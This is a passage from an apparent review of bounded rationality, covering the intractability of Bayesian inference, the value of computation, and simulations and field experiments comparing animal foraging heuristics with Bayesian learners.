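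Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact posteriors in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that a network can encode a logic puzzle, such as a list of conditions on thirty variables like "A is true or B is false". In the network, a coin toss decides each variable, and one more variable is true if every condition holds and false otherwise. The probability that this last variable is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast way of calculating probabilities in any network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

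Approximating the answer does not help in general. An estimate guaranteed to be within 10% of the true probability would still distinguish zero from a positive number, so it would solve the puzzle too. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed distance of the true posterior is also NP-hard, and that randomised methods almost certainly cannot do it quickly. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) uses these results to argue against psychologists who accept that exact inference is too hard for a brain but assume that approximate inference is easy. When the task is to find the most probable explanation, even finding an explanation whose probability exceeds a fixed level, however low, is NP-hard.

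Choosing what to observe appears to be harder still. An animal with thirty cues available and time for five has 142,506 sets to compare. Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that picking the best set is intractable even in some networks where posteriors are easy to calculate. Computing the value of information for just one given set can also be intractable, even if a single hidden cause produces all the cues independently, as when a patch's richness affects its scent, colour and number of insects. The posterior then takes about one multiplication per cue, but the value of information is an average over every combination of results, and thirty yes-or-no cues have about a billion combinations.

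Some cases are easy. Readings from one thermometer over a day form a chain: once the noon temperature is known, the morning's readings add nothing to a prediction of the afternoon's. A planner can therefore deal with the morning and afternoon separately, and Krause and Guestrin give a fast method for finding the best times to take readings. With two correlated thermometers, the problem becomes intractable again.

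They also compared the optimal choice with a greedy rule that adds whichever observation helps most at each step. On temperature records from a laboratory building, the optimal choice reduced uncertainty by several percent more than the greedy rule when fewer than about half of the 24 hourly readings were allowed. With many readings, the two chose almost the same times. In a task of asking experts about the boundaries of certain stretches of DNA, the optimal choice made 25% fewer errors after six questions.

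A greedy rule is more dependable for reducing uncertainty than for raising the payoff. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, gives a fast method that, under certain conditions, gets close to 63% of the greatest possible reduction in uncertainty. The method relies on diminishing returns, which payoffs often lack. In the experiment with coloured balls, a greedy rule based only on payoffs would not buy even one ball after three reds and a blue, because it takes at least three more to change the guess.

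### What worst-case results leave open

These worst-case results rule out a fast procedure that is right for every network, but an animal meets only some networks. Exact inference is feasible if each variable has few possible values and the network is close enough to a simple branching tree. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) describes this condition as well known. Approximation is feasible if the network has no extreme probabilities. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives a fast randomised method for such networks and notes that the hardness proof applies to networks with extreme probabilities. The logic puzzle involves extreme probabilities because it needs a variable that is certain to be false if any condition fails, but few cues in nature are that strict.

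Kwisthout and colleagues conclude from this that if an approximate method works well on realistic problems, those problems must have some structure that makes them easy, and that a researcher who thinks the brain uses the method should say what the structure is. The same applies to rules of thumb. A fast rule that matched the optimiser everywhere would also solve the logic puzzles, so we can be fairly confident that neither evolution nor training has produced one. Doing well in the places where an animal's ancestors lived is a much weaker requirement. We need simulations and experiments to find out how far such a rule falls short of the optimiser there.

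### Thinking as a costly act

Even an easy calculation takes time and energy. In 1968, a year after his proof about free observations, I. J. Good suggested that a chess program should choose which lines of play to examine by how much they are likely to improve its move, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory that treats thinking as an act with a cost and an expected benefit. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved (*Learning to select computations*, 2017). The agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

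If the agent can perform only one more computation, the formula is

value of computation = E[payoff of the best action afterwards] − payoff of the best action now − cost

The value of a computation is defined like the value of information, with a computation in place of an observation and the cost of computing subtracted. It is never positive for an agent with unlimited computing power, because such an agent already knows how every calculation would turn out. The theory is therefore about agents that cannot optimise exactly.

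A small example of the kind Hay and colleagues analyse shows why stopping early can be right. Suppose a game-playing program has a safe move worth 30 points and a risky move that wins 60 points or nothing. The chance of winning is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the risky move is also worth 30 points on average. The program can simulate the risky move, but loses 3 points for each simulation.

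If the first simulation is a win, the expected payoff of the risky move rises to 40. If the simulation is a loss, that payoff falls to 20 and the program chooses the safe move. The expected payoff with one simulation is therefore 1/2 × 40 + 1/2 × 30 = 35, a gain of 5 for a cost of 3, so the first simulation is worthwhile.

Now suppose the first simulation was a win. A second simulation could at worst bring the risky move back to 30, equal to the safe one, so by itself it is worth nothing. If the second and third are both losses, the risky move falls to 24, and switching to the safe one gains 6. This has a one in six chance of happening, so planning to run up to two more simulations is worth 1 point on average. That is less than the 3 points the program would lose by running the second simulation alone. It should therefore stop after one simulation, even though that gives very little information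 about the risky move.

The program could go wrong if it considered only one simulation at a time. If each simulation deducted 0.5 points, the program would still calculate no benefit from the second and stop. But running a second simulation, and a third if the second is a loss, gains an average of 1 point for an average deduction of only about 0.67. Hay and colleagues prove that this short-sighted rule never continues when it should stop, though it may stop too early.

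They also prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation, which here is 15 / 3 = 5. A particular run can exceed this limit. For example, if the risky move's chance of winning were either 1/3 or 2/3, a win followed by a loss would leave the program with the same beliefs it had at the start. If the cost of a simulation were low enough, it should then carry on, even if the total cost already exceeded what the decision is worth.

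Designers of AI systems have adopted this way of weighing costs and benefits. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to how long a language model should reason. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to when an agent that operates software should reason, use a tool, gather evidence or check its results.

### Deciding how long to think

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) describe a Mars rover planning its next move as a sandstorm approaches. Planning for longer gives a better move but uses power and may leave the rover in the storm. They show that deciding optimally when to plan is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself, but it still takes appreciably longer. The rover must therefore also decide how to divide its time between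 planning and deciding whether to plan. That decision takes time too, and the regress has no end. The rover might also have to run its planner to completion to find out whether running it was worthwhile. In practice, they use the short-sighted rule, which the rover applies again after each bout of planning.

Another answer is to optimise the procedure instead of each decision. Russell and Devika Subramanian took this approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). An agent is bounded optimal if no other program that its hardware could run would do better in its environment. An engineer, natural selection or earlier learning can find the program, and the agent then only has to run it. The regress stops because the agent doesn't have to prove that its program is the best.

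Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people, treating human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. A researcher specifies a person's goals, environment and mental limits, then works out which procedure would do best, taking into account the effort it requires. The person can follow that procedure without doing the researcher's calculation. Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational, since evolution and learning may not have found the best ones.

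This means the agent doesn't face the regress, but the predictions then depend on the costs the researcher assumes. A researcher who can choose any costs can make many rules look optimal, much as one who can choose any prior can make almost any behaviour look Bayesian. The assumed costs therefore need independent evidence, such as measurements of how long people take. Colombo (2020) finds resource-rational analysis convincing as a method for studying the mind but not as a standard for judging whether people are rational.

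### When ignoring information improves predictions

So far, the case for rules of thumb has been that they save effort. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) claim that a rule that ignores information can also be more accurate, even if information and computation are free. Their main example is take-the-best, which checks cues in order of validity and decides by the first one that differs between the options. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives when it does differ.

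Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best in 1999 on 20 real data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They compared it with tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, and with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a weight for each cue. Regression best fitted the cases used to estimate its weights. On new cases, both simple rules were more accurate than regression on average, and take-the-best used 2.4 cues per question while the other two methods used 7.7.

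Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results with a formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average answer over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its answers change from sample to sample, and noise is the error no method could remove.

Suppose 60% of patches are rich in half of all regions and 40% are rich in the other half. An animal estimates the share of rich patches in its region after seeing four patches. If it always guesses 50%, it is wrong by 0.1 every time, so its squared error is 0.01, all of it from bias. If it uses the share in its sample, its estimate is unbiased but has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06, so its expected squared error is six times as large. The sample gives the better estimate only after more than 24 patches.

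More complicated methods have the same problem. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of varying flexibility to samples of 30 daily temperatures in London. More flexible curves fitted the sample better, but a moderately simple one best predicted temperatures on other days. Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring how the cues are related. When Gigerenzer and Brighton made it account for those relationships in a test on city populations, its accuracy fell to about the level of more complex methods.

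Ignoring the relationships between cues does not always help. In an artificial environment where the cues were unrelated and each outweighed all the less valid ones combined, take-the-best had no bias but still did worse than the version that considers relationships, because its variance was higher. The case for take-the-best therefore depends on the environment and the sample size.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

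These results are consistent with Good's theorem, which implies that free information cannot hurt an agent that updates by Bayes' rule from a correct prior. The animal that relies on its sample does not update this way. If it sees four rich patches out of four, it concludes that every patch in the region is rich. An exact Bayesian who knew about the two kinds of region would estimate that 57% are rich, or 54% after seeing three rich patches out of four. The Bayesian's average squared error is about 0.0086, compared with 0.01 from ignoring the sample and 0.06 from taking it at face value.

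*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) makes this argument for tallying and take-the-best. It starts with a Bayesian form of regression whose prior fixes the direction in which each cue points and makes small weights more probable than large ones. If the prior is very weak, the data determine the weights, much as in ordinary regression. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and become more nearly equal. In the limit, only the number of cues on each side matters, so the model makes the same choices as tallying.

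The paper uses a second model for take-the-best, with a prior that suppresses what the data show about the relationships between cues. In the limit, each cue's weight depends only on its own validity. The model then matches take-the-best if it also decides by the single strongest cue. That decision rule does not follow from the prior, so the result explains the order of the cues better than it explains why anyone would stop at the first useful one.

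On the same 20 datasets, a prior of intermediate strength always predicted best, whether the models learned from 10 comparisons or 115. On this account, the heuristics do well because a strong prior is closer to the truth than no prior. In one reanalysis of house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100, as we would expect if regression does badly mainly because it overfits small samples.

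There are two good replies to the claim that discarding information is better even when using it costs nothing. Gigerenzer and Brighton show that simple rules can beat several standard statistical methods, but none of those methods is an exact optimiser with a correct prior. Parpart and colleagues show that giving information less weight predicts better than discarding it, at least on the data they studied.

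Parpart and colleagues do not show that an animal or a person could do this. They found the best strength by trying many and scoring each on new cases, but an agent must already have a suitable strength, from inheritance or experience. They also accept that the intermediate models may be too hard for a brain to compute, in which case heuristics could be efficient approximations to them. The gain may also be too small to justify the effort. In the example with two kinds of region, remembering four patches and weighing them correctly reduces the squared error from 0.01 to 0.0086. An animal that assumes half the patches are rich does almost as well without remembering any.

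## Simulations that compare rules of thumb with Bayesian learners

Researchers simulate animals in artificial environments to find out how often a simple rule does almost as well as exact Bayesian learning. A simulation can show that an animal would gain very little from exact calculation, but it cannot show which rule any real animal follows.

### Energy reserves as a memory

In *Trust your gut*, Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018) simulated an animal trying to survive a winter of 2,000 time steps, each about an hour long. Food is either plentiful or scarce, with a 1% chance of switching at each step, so a period lasts 100 steps on average. An animal foraging as hard as it can finds food in 70% of steps when food is plentiful and in 30% when it is scarce. An item of food provides 5 or 6 units of energy, and the animal uses 1 unit per step. It can store up to 100 units, and it starves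 if its reserves reach zero.

At every step the animal chooses how hard to forage. Foraging harder brings in more food, but doubling the effort quadruples the risk from predators. Large reserves add to the risk because they make the animal less agile. In a shortage, an animal that knew the food supply should forage harder if its reserves were below about 30 units, to avoid starving. With larger reserves, it should forage less and wait until the same risk would bring in more food.

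Higginson and colleagues calculated the best version of each of five strategies. In all five, the animal adjusts its effort to its reserves. The strategies differ in what the animal assumes about the food supply.

| Strategy | What the animal assumes about the food supply |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Always knows whether food is plentiful or scarce |
| Bayesian learning | Updates a probability by Bayes' rule after each success or failure |
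| Reserve-based | Judges only from its current reserves |
| Optimal bias | Holds one fixed probability, chosen to maximise survival |
| Pessimist | Assumes that food is always scarce |

Survival under the reserve-based strategy was within 1% of survival under Bayesian learning in most of the environments, and within 0.04% in the standard one described above. There, Bayesian learning would save at most four more animals in every 10,000. Even perfect knowledge usually improved survival by much less than 5%.

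Reserves work as a memory because they rise when food is plentiful and fall when it is scarce. An animal that always foraged at 40% effort would gain about 0.54 units per step in good times and lose 0.34 in bad ones. Its reserves would rise by 54 units over an average good period and fall by 34 over an average bad one. Low reserves therefore suggest that food has recently been scarce and, because conditions tend to persist, probably still is.

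The reserve-based strategy is simple to follow, but deriving it took a lot of information. The researchers computed the best effort for every level of reserves, taking into account how likely food is to be plentiful at that level. In nature, selection would have to produce an inherited rule over many generations, and that rule would reflect how often the food supply changes and by how much. An animal with a poorly adapted response to its reserves could do far worse. The simulation shows that a detailed record of successes and failures adds little once an animal has a well-adapted rule and can sense its own reserves.

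### When Bayesian learning does better

Bayesian learning has a clear advantage when periods last only about 20 steps and the food supply differs greatly between them. At the rates above, 20 steps change the reserves by only 7 to 11 units, so the level of reserves mostly reflects earlier periods. A Bayesian learner can respond much faster. Suppose an animal foraging at full effort finds food in 85% of steps in good times and 15% in bad ones. If it starts out thinking good and bad times equally likely, two failures in a row use only 2 units of energy and reduce the probability that food is plentiful to below 5%.

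In other environments, where conditions change very quickly, differ only slightly or are nearly always the same, an animal with a fixed belief about the food supply does about as well as one that tracks it. The best fixed belief was always an underestimate of how often food was plentiful, because eating too little in bad times does more harm than eating too much in good ones.

Predicting which strategy would evolve also requires knowing the penalty an animal incurs for using each one, which Higginson and colleagues say nobody can yet measure. They assumed a penalty for the reserve-based strategy, twice that for Bayesian learning and none for fixed beliefs. Under these assumptions, the reserve-based strategy does best where good and bad periods are about equally common and do not alternate too fast. Bayesian learning does best mainly where large changes come in fairly quick succession. The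 factor of two is arbitrary, and a larger one would shrink the range of environments that favour Bayesian learning. But any animal has to monitor its reserves to avoid starving, so the reserve-based strategy may add almost no penalty.

### Environments that change at an unfamiliar rate

An inherited rule can be out of date. Higginson and colleagues tested strategies adapted to periods of one average length in environments where periods were longer or shorter, averaging from 2 to 2,000 steps. In these tests, animals that always knew the current food supply often survived less well than the Bayesian learners and the reserve-based animals.

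This result is consistent with the theorem that free information cannot hurt, because the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities are correct, and these animals were wrong about how long conditions would last. Suppose an animal with large reserves knows that food is scarce and expects the shortage to end within 20 steps. It will forage little and live off its reserves. If the shortage lasts 200 steps, it will have used up reserves that it needs later. A reserve-based animal with the same reserves would behave as if food were plentiful and keep foraging.

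When the animals' expectations were badly wrong, the reserve-based strategy beat Bayesian learning if periods were actually long, because reserves then had time to adjust. Bayesian learning did better if periods were actually short. The test covered only one kind of change, since the amount of food in good and bad periods and the danger from predators stayed the same.

A rule adapted to a changing environment can also look irrational in a constant one. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes simulations in which rich and poor periods alternate slowly and a different food is best in each. The simulated animals evolve to value a food more if they were hungry when they learned about it. Hunger is a sign that conditions are poor, which is when choosing well matters most. In a laboratory where conditions never change, the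 same rule can make an animal prefer the less profitable of two foods.

### The linear learning rule

An animal can also keep a running estimate of how good each option is. Many models of animal learning do this with the linear learning rule, which the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller introduced in the 1950s. In the form used by Groß, Houston and colleagues (2008), in *Simple learning rules to cope with changing environments*, it is

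new estimate = k × latest outcome + (1 − k) × old estimate

The outcome is 1 if the animal gets a reward and 0 if it does not. The learning rate, k, is between 0 and 1. Suppose k is 0.2 and the animal starts with an estimate of 1. After one failure the estimate is 0.8, and after a second it is 0.64. If the animal then gets a reward, the estimate rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.712. The latest outcome has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128. Old outcomes lose their influence, as they should in a changing environment, and the animal has to remember only one number for each option.

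*Linear Learning in Changing Environments* (Klumpp, 2005) compared this rule with exact Bayesian updating. In one simulation, a hidden state has a 5% chance of switching between two values each period, and a signal matches the state 75% of the time. The agent guesses each signal before it arrives and earns 1 if it is right. After an undecided agent sees one signal, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.725 that the next period's state will match that signal. The linear rule with a learning rate of 0.22 gives 0.61, but both agents make the same guess.

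The best linear rule disagreed with Bayes' rule in about 2% of periods. In most of these the Bayesian was nearly undecided, so the disagreements reduced the linear rule's payoff only slightly. It earned 99.84% of the Bayesian's payoff, the lowest figure in the six two-state environments that Klumpp reports. Random guessing is right half the time and the Bayesian about 65% of the time, and the linear rule achieved 99.6% of the Bayesian's gain over random guessing. With ten possible states and weaker signals, it disagreed with Bayes' rule in 9% of periods and achieved 98% of the gain.

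In some environments, a linear rule and a Bayesian never disagree. If signals are correct 85% of the time and the state has at least a 12.75% chance of switching each period, a Bayesian always follows the latest signal, because older ones are too out of date to outweigh it. A linear rule with a learning rate of at least 0.5 also always follows the latest signal.

Choosing a suitable learning rate matters more. In the environment with a 5% chance of switching, an agent with a rate of 0.05 guessed wrong in 20% of periods because it was slow to notice changes. An agent with a rate of 0.45 guessed wrong in 12.5% of periods because it mistook chance signals for real changes.

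Linear rules come so close partly because Bayes' rule is itself nearly linear when evidence is weak. Castellano (2015), in *Bayes' rule and bias roles in the evolution of decision making*, shows this for a female judging whether a male is better than average. The strength of the evidence, measured by the logarithm of the exact odds, is roughly proportional to how far above average the male seems. Suppose her errors are as large as the real differences between males. If a male seems one standard deviation above average (measured by the real differences), the odds that he really is above average are about 3.2 to 1 by either calculation. At three standard deviations, Bayes' rule gives 58 to 1 and the linear version 34 to 1, but a female who wants a better-than-average mate would accept him either way.

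### Learners that stop exploring

Klumpp's agent receives a signal whatever it does, but an animal often has to try a food source to learn about it. The linear rule has a weakness in such cases.

Groß and colleagues simulated an agent choosing repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward drift over time. One version of the agent always takes the option with the higher estimate and leaves its estimate for the other option unchanged. They scored this version on a scale from 0, for an agent with no information, to 100, for one that always knows the true chances. The agent with no information gets a reward in 50% of trials, and the fully informed agent gets one in 64% when switching is free. They did not include a Bayesian learner, so the score measures how much of the value of full information the agent obtains by following the rule.

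The score peaked after about 20 trials in quickly changing environments and after about 200 in slowly changing ones, then fell towards zero. The agent updates only the option it chooses, so the lower of its two estimates can never rise, but that estimate can sink further when both options have a run of failures. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, the current option's estimate is 0.9 and the other's is 0.3. The agent will switch after five failures in a row. If the other estimate has sunk to 0.01, the agent needs 21 failures in a row to switch, so it can miss a large improvement in the neglected option for a very long time.

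Groß and colleagues corrected this by letting the estimate for the unchosen option drift back towards 1. If the estimate moves 1% of the remaining distance after each trial, it climbs from 0.01 to about 0.40 in 50 trials. Four failures in a row are then enough to make the agent switch. With this change, performance held up throughout simulations of up to a billion trials. The original problem could affect a real animal within a day, since an animal that chooses every six seconds makes over 7,000 choices in 12 hours.

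An exact optimiser would return to a neglected option once the value of information was high enough. The drift has a similar effect without any calculation, but it has to be faster in environments that change faster.

### How much learning adds to an inherited rule

In *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) measured how much an animal that already has a good inherited rule gains from learning. Their forager uses up the food in a patch and leaves when finding one more unit takes longer than some threshold. One type of forager inherits the best fixed threshold for its environment. Another, the learner, adjusts its threshold after each patch using the linear rule.

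For example, suppose the learner spends 25 steps travelling to a patch and 50 steps finding 5 units of food there, an average of 15 steps per unit. If its threshold was 20 and its learning rate is 0.2, the new threshold is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 15 = 19. The learner will leave the next patch slightly sooner because food seems easier to find elsewhere.

The value of learning is how much more a learner gathers than an animal with a fixed, inherited threshold over a season of 4,000 steps. It was zero or negative when the average food supply stayed constant, since the inherited threshold was already right. Learning helped when food became more plentiful during the season, because a learner did most of its exploring early, when it had little to lose, and benefited later. When food became scarcer, the fixed threshold did better, because exploring early meant giving up the best feeding. Learning is also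 easiest when patches are alike and conditions are steady, which is when an animal needs it least.

Eliassen and colleagues also simulated a "farsighted" forager that always knew the best threshold, and it did only slightly better than the learner. A Bayesian learner that judged patches in the same way could not beat the farsighted forager, so tracking the average food supply in a more sophisticated way would have helped little. Judging the current patch better offered more room for improvement, and Bayesian updating might help with that.

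When food came in large, rare items, a forager that judged the current patch and left after a long wait did worse than one that spent a fixed time in every patch. The first forager often mistook bad luck for an empty patch, so the realised value of information was negative. An exact optimiser would have avoided this loss by giving the waiting times less weight or ignoring them.

The environment in these simulations was the same every year, which favours inherited rules. Eliassen and colleagues therefore think they underestimated the value of learning.

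Learning again helped only a little in *Bayesian approximations and extensions* (Lange and Dukas, 2009), which simulated male fruit flies deciding which females to court. Females with a strong scent were more likely to accept, and males could learn from experience how strong the scent should be before they courted. The study simulated 10,000 flies for each of five strategies, including a threshold calculated from Bayes' theorem, a linear approximation to it and a fixed threshold. Learning improved mating success by at most 3% to 4%, or about 0.1 matings on a lifetime average of about three.

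The linear approximation did as well as the Bayesian calculation in most cases, and better when the flies inherited little information about females. It could do better because the "Bayesian" flies were not exact optimisers. They estimated two averages from a handful of encounters and ignored the uncertainty in those estimates, which an exact optimiser would have allowed for.

### Who sets the learning rate

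In most of these simulations, the researchers searched for the best settings for each simple rule. Klumpp also tested whether selection could lead to a good learning rate. Half of the starting population were Bayesians, and the rest followed linear rules with 50 different rates. Types that earned more increased their share of the population, and the simulation deducted about 0.15% from the Bayesians' earnings. At first the Bayesians spread, because most of the linear learners had poor rates. After about 800 rounds of selection, linear learners with rates close to the best began to take over, and by about 4,500 rounds the Bayesians had almost died out.

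This outcome also depends on an assumed penalty for the Bayesian learners, which is about the same size as the 0.16% that the best linear rule loses by being inexact. Without the penalty, the Bayesians should have won. Still, the run shows that selection can produce a good learning rate without anyone calculating it. Similarly, in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024), simulated evolution produced a fairly simple learning mechanism that adapted efficiently to change.

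An agent may also not need a well-chosen learning rate. *Partial models for learning in nonstationary environments* (2025) describes Hetlearn, a model that runs several learners with different rates in parallel and tracks how well each has done recently. It performs somewhat worse in stable environments but better in ones that change unpredictably. Its settings can vary tenfold without making it perform worse.

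The closer a simple rule comes to Bayesian performance, the harder it is to tell from behaviour which of the two an animal uses. Lange and Dukas point out that an experiment confirming a Bayesian prediction may equally well confirm the simple rule. Higginson and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish them in foraging. Hormones such as ghrelin and leptin help to regulate feeding, so an experimenter could use them to alter an animal's perception of its reserves without changing how much food it finds. An animal that uses its reserves as a memory of past foraging should then forage differently, while one that relies only on its record of successes and failures should not.

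## Experiments and field studies on animals

Some biologists take it for granted that animals can handle probabilities, while others consider the evidence scant. Valone (2024) gathers the evidence in favour in *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals*, and writes that the review is not meant to be critical. Because it collects experiments that supported the Bayesian view, it cannot be used to estimate how often animals fail such tests. Several of the results also have simpler explanations.

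### Food left behind in pairs of patches

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers hide different amounts of food in two neighbouring patches, for example by mixing seeds into trays of sand. The animal cannot see how much food each patch holds. When it stops foraging, the researchers measure what is left.

Valone and Brown worked out in 1989 how much food four kinds of forager would leave in a patch. The table applies their reasoning to patches of 12 and 8 items, assuming that an animal finds food at a rate proportional to the amount remaining.

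| Forager | When it leaves | Left of 12 | Left of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | When a patch is down to 3 items, which it always knows | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Fixed time | After the same time in every patch | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Assessor | When its average harvest since arriving falls to a set level | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Bayesian | When it estimates that 3 items remain | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The assessor stays too long in the rich patch because its early finds keep the average high. The Bayesian does the opposite, because its prior pulls every estimate towards the typical patch. Suppose that patches contain 10 items on average, and that the prior counts for as much as one fully searched patch with 10 items in it. After searching a fraction p of a patch and finding x items, the Bayesian estimates the number remaining as

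(10 + x)(1 − p) / (1 + p)

In the rich patch, the forager has found about 8.7 items after searching 72% of the area. It estimates that 3 are left, when there are 3.3. In the poor patch, it has found 5.4 items after searching 67% of the area and again estimates that 3 are left, when there are 2.6.

It makes sense for an animal to underuse rich patches if it cannot see what they contain. Under the marginal value theorem, the usual benchmark, a fully informed animal should leave each patch when its rate of finding food there has dropped to the average for the whole environment. In *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies*, Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2021) show that where food is scarce or patches are hard to judge, even an ideal Bayesian forager stays longer than the theorem predicts in poor patches and leaves rich ones sooner.

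Valone lists nine species that leave food in the Bayesian pattern: the red knot, Inca dove, common crane, lesser spotted woodpecker, Merriam's kangaroo rat, Arizona pocket mouse, round-tailed ground squirrel, degu and chimpanzee.

However, a simpler rule that uses no prior can produce the same pattern. Suppose an animal always leaves a patch after the same length of time without a find, and that in that time it has a 26% chance of finding any particular item that remains. On average, it will leave behind 5.4 items in a patch of 12 and 4.4 in a patch of 8. The average is higher in the patch of 12 because the animal may have an unlucky spell and leave before it is down to 8 items, and if it does get down to 8, it is in the same position as an animal that started there. The difference shrinks when patches hold many small items, because luck then matters less. The four-way comparison does not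 include this rule.

The experiment on degus, South American rodents, lasted long enough to show learning. Vásquez and colleagues gave each of 24 wild-caught animals a tray with 12 grams of food and another with 8 grams, for four to five hours a day over 21 days. The richer tray was always in the same place. On days 1 to 4, the degus treated the trays alike. On days 5 to 16, they took more from the richer tray but still left more in it, as a Bayesian forager would. From day 17, they left equal amounts in both, as an omniscient forager would.

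Valone interprets this as a change of strategy as the animals learned. But the middle stage is weak evidence for a prior, because the leftovers began in a ratio of 12 to 8 and ended equal, and any ratio in between counts as Bayesian. A degu that gradually moved its effort towards the better tray, perhaps by the linear learning rule, would have to pass through that stage. The group average would too if some degus learned sooner than others.

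### Animals trained on different priors

A more direct method is to give animals different priors and then show them the same evidence. Lima (1984), in *Downy Woodpecker Foraging Behavior*, did this with free-living woodpeckers. The patches were thin, identical-looking logs, each with 24 covered holes. Some logs were empty, and the others had food in all, half or a quarter of their holes, depending on the environment. After the birds had weeks of experience with one environment, Lima counted how many holes they opened in an empty log before giving up.

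If the other logs are full, a single empty hole proves that a log is empty. If 60% of logs are empty and the rest are half full, the probability that a log contains food falls from 40% at the start to 25% after one empty hole, 14% after two and 7% after three. The best number of empty holes to open is 1 in the full environment, 3 in the half-full one and 6 in the quarter-full one. Valone gives the birds' averages as about 1, 4 and 6.

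Lima was more guarded, describing the agreement as qualitative, not quantitative. The model predicts a single number for each environment, but the birds' numbers varied from log to log, and the most common one matched the prediction in two of the three environments. Lima suggested that the birds might count poorly, or might be checking whether the environment had changed. Lima also compared their behaviour with some simple mechanisms from the literature, such as a fixed giving-up time, and concluded that the woodpeckers were doing something more sophisticated.

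The variation was less harmful than it looks. In *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, Green (2004) calculated how much food a forager would get by following different rules in the half-full environment. Searching one hole takes one unit of time, and flying to the next log takes four.

| Rule | Food items per unit of time | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
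| Search every log completely | 0.171 | 56% |
| Leave if the first 3 holes are empty, otherwise search the whole log | 0.295 | 98% |
| The birds' actual behaviour | 0.286 | 94% |
| Exact optimum | 0.303 | 100% |

The main difference between the exact optimum and the simple rule is that the optimal bird also leaves once it has found nearly all the food, which requires counting to about twelve. An optimiser gains 0.131 items per unit of time by using what it learns in each log. The woodpeckers gained about 0.115, so their realised value of information was 87% of the optimiser's. By the same calculation, a bird that left after 2, 3, 4 or 5 empty holes would gain at least 94% of the maximum.

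Valone trained wild black-chinned hummingbirds on patches of 12 artificial flowers. In the simple environment, either two or five flowers in each patch contained nectar. In the complex environment, anywhere from zero to seven did. Valone predicted that a bird that knew its environment would tolerate fewer empty flowers before leaving a patch the more nectar it had already found there, because less could remain. A bird that judged a patch only by its success there would tolerate more. In the simple environment, six of seven birds tolerated fewer empty flowers as they found more nectar, and the decline was statistically significant in four. In the complex environment, two birds showed a significant decline and three a significant increase.

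Even the clear result has another explanation. A hummingbird that always probed eight flowers and then left would average 3.5 empty ones in a row before leaving if it had found one reward, but only 1.25 if it had found three. An exact optimiser in the simple environment also would not become steadily less patient. It would become more patient after a third reward, because that reward shows that the patch is one of those with five, so two more must remain.

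In 2009, Biernaskie and colleagues tested whether finding a reward could make bumblebees more likely to leave a patch in one environment and more likely to stay in another. Some bees learned an environment in which five of the 12 flowers in every patch held a reward. Others learned that half the patches had one reward and half had nine. In the uniform environment, each reward means that one fewer is left, and these bees became less likely to stay with each one they found. In the variable environment, a reward in the first flower raises the probability of a good patch from 50% to 90%, and a second reward makes it certain, with seven still to come. Bees trained there were least likely to leave just after their second reward. Bees that left after a fixed number of probes or a fixed giving-up time would not respond to rewards in opposite ways in the two environments.

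### Mice in an environment that changes from day to day

The woodpeckers had weeks to learn one environment. Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2025), in *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*, studied mice that were also uncertain about the environment. Eight mice ran back and forth between two ports that released drops of sugar water at a falling rate, and each port refilled before the mouse returned. The track was 1 or 4 metres long, and how quickly the rate fell changed from day to day. When a drop came late, the mouse could not tell whether this was due to chance or a faster decline that day.

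The mice stayed longer when the ports depleted slowly and when the other port was further away, as the marginal value theorem prescribes. The researchers then compared how well several models predicted the length of each visit. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in seconds for days when the drops came at fairly regular intervals and days when their timing was much more random.

| When the model mouse leaves | Regular drops | Random drops |
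|---|---|---|
| After a fixed time | 4.88 | 4.92 |
| After a fixed time since the last drop | 5.86 | 4.67 |
| After a fixed number of drops | 6.57 | 7.03 |
| At the optimal time for a mouse that knows the environment | 4.90 | 4.85 |
| At the best time given beliefs fitted to the mice's behaviour | 4.10 | 3.98 |
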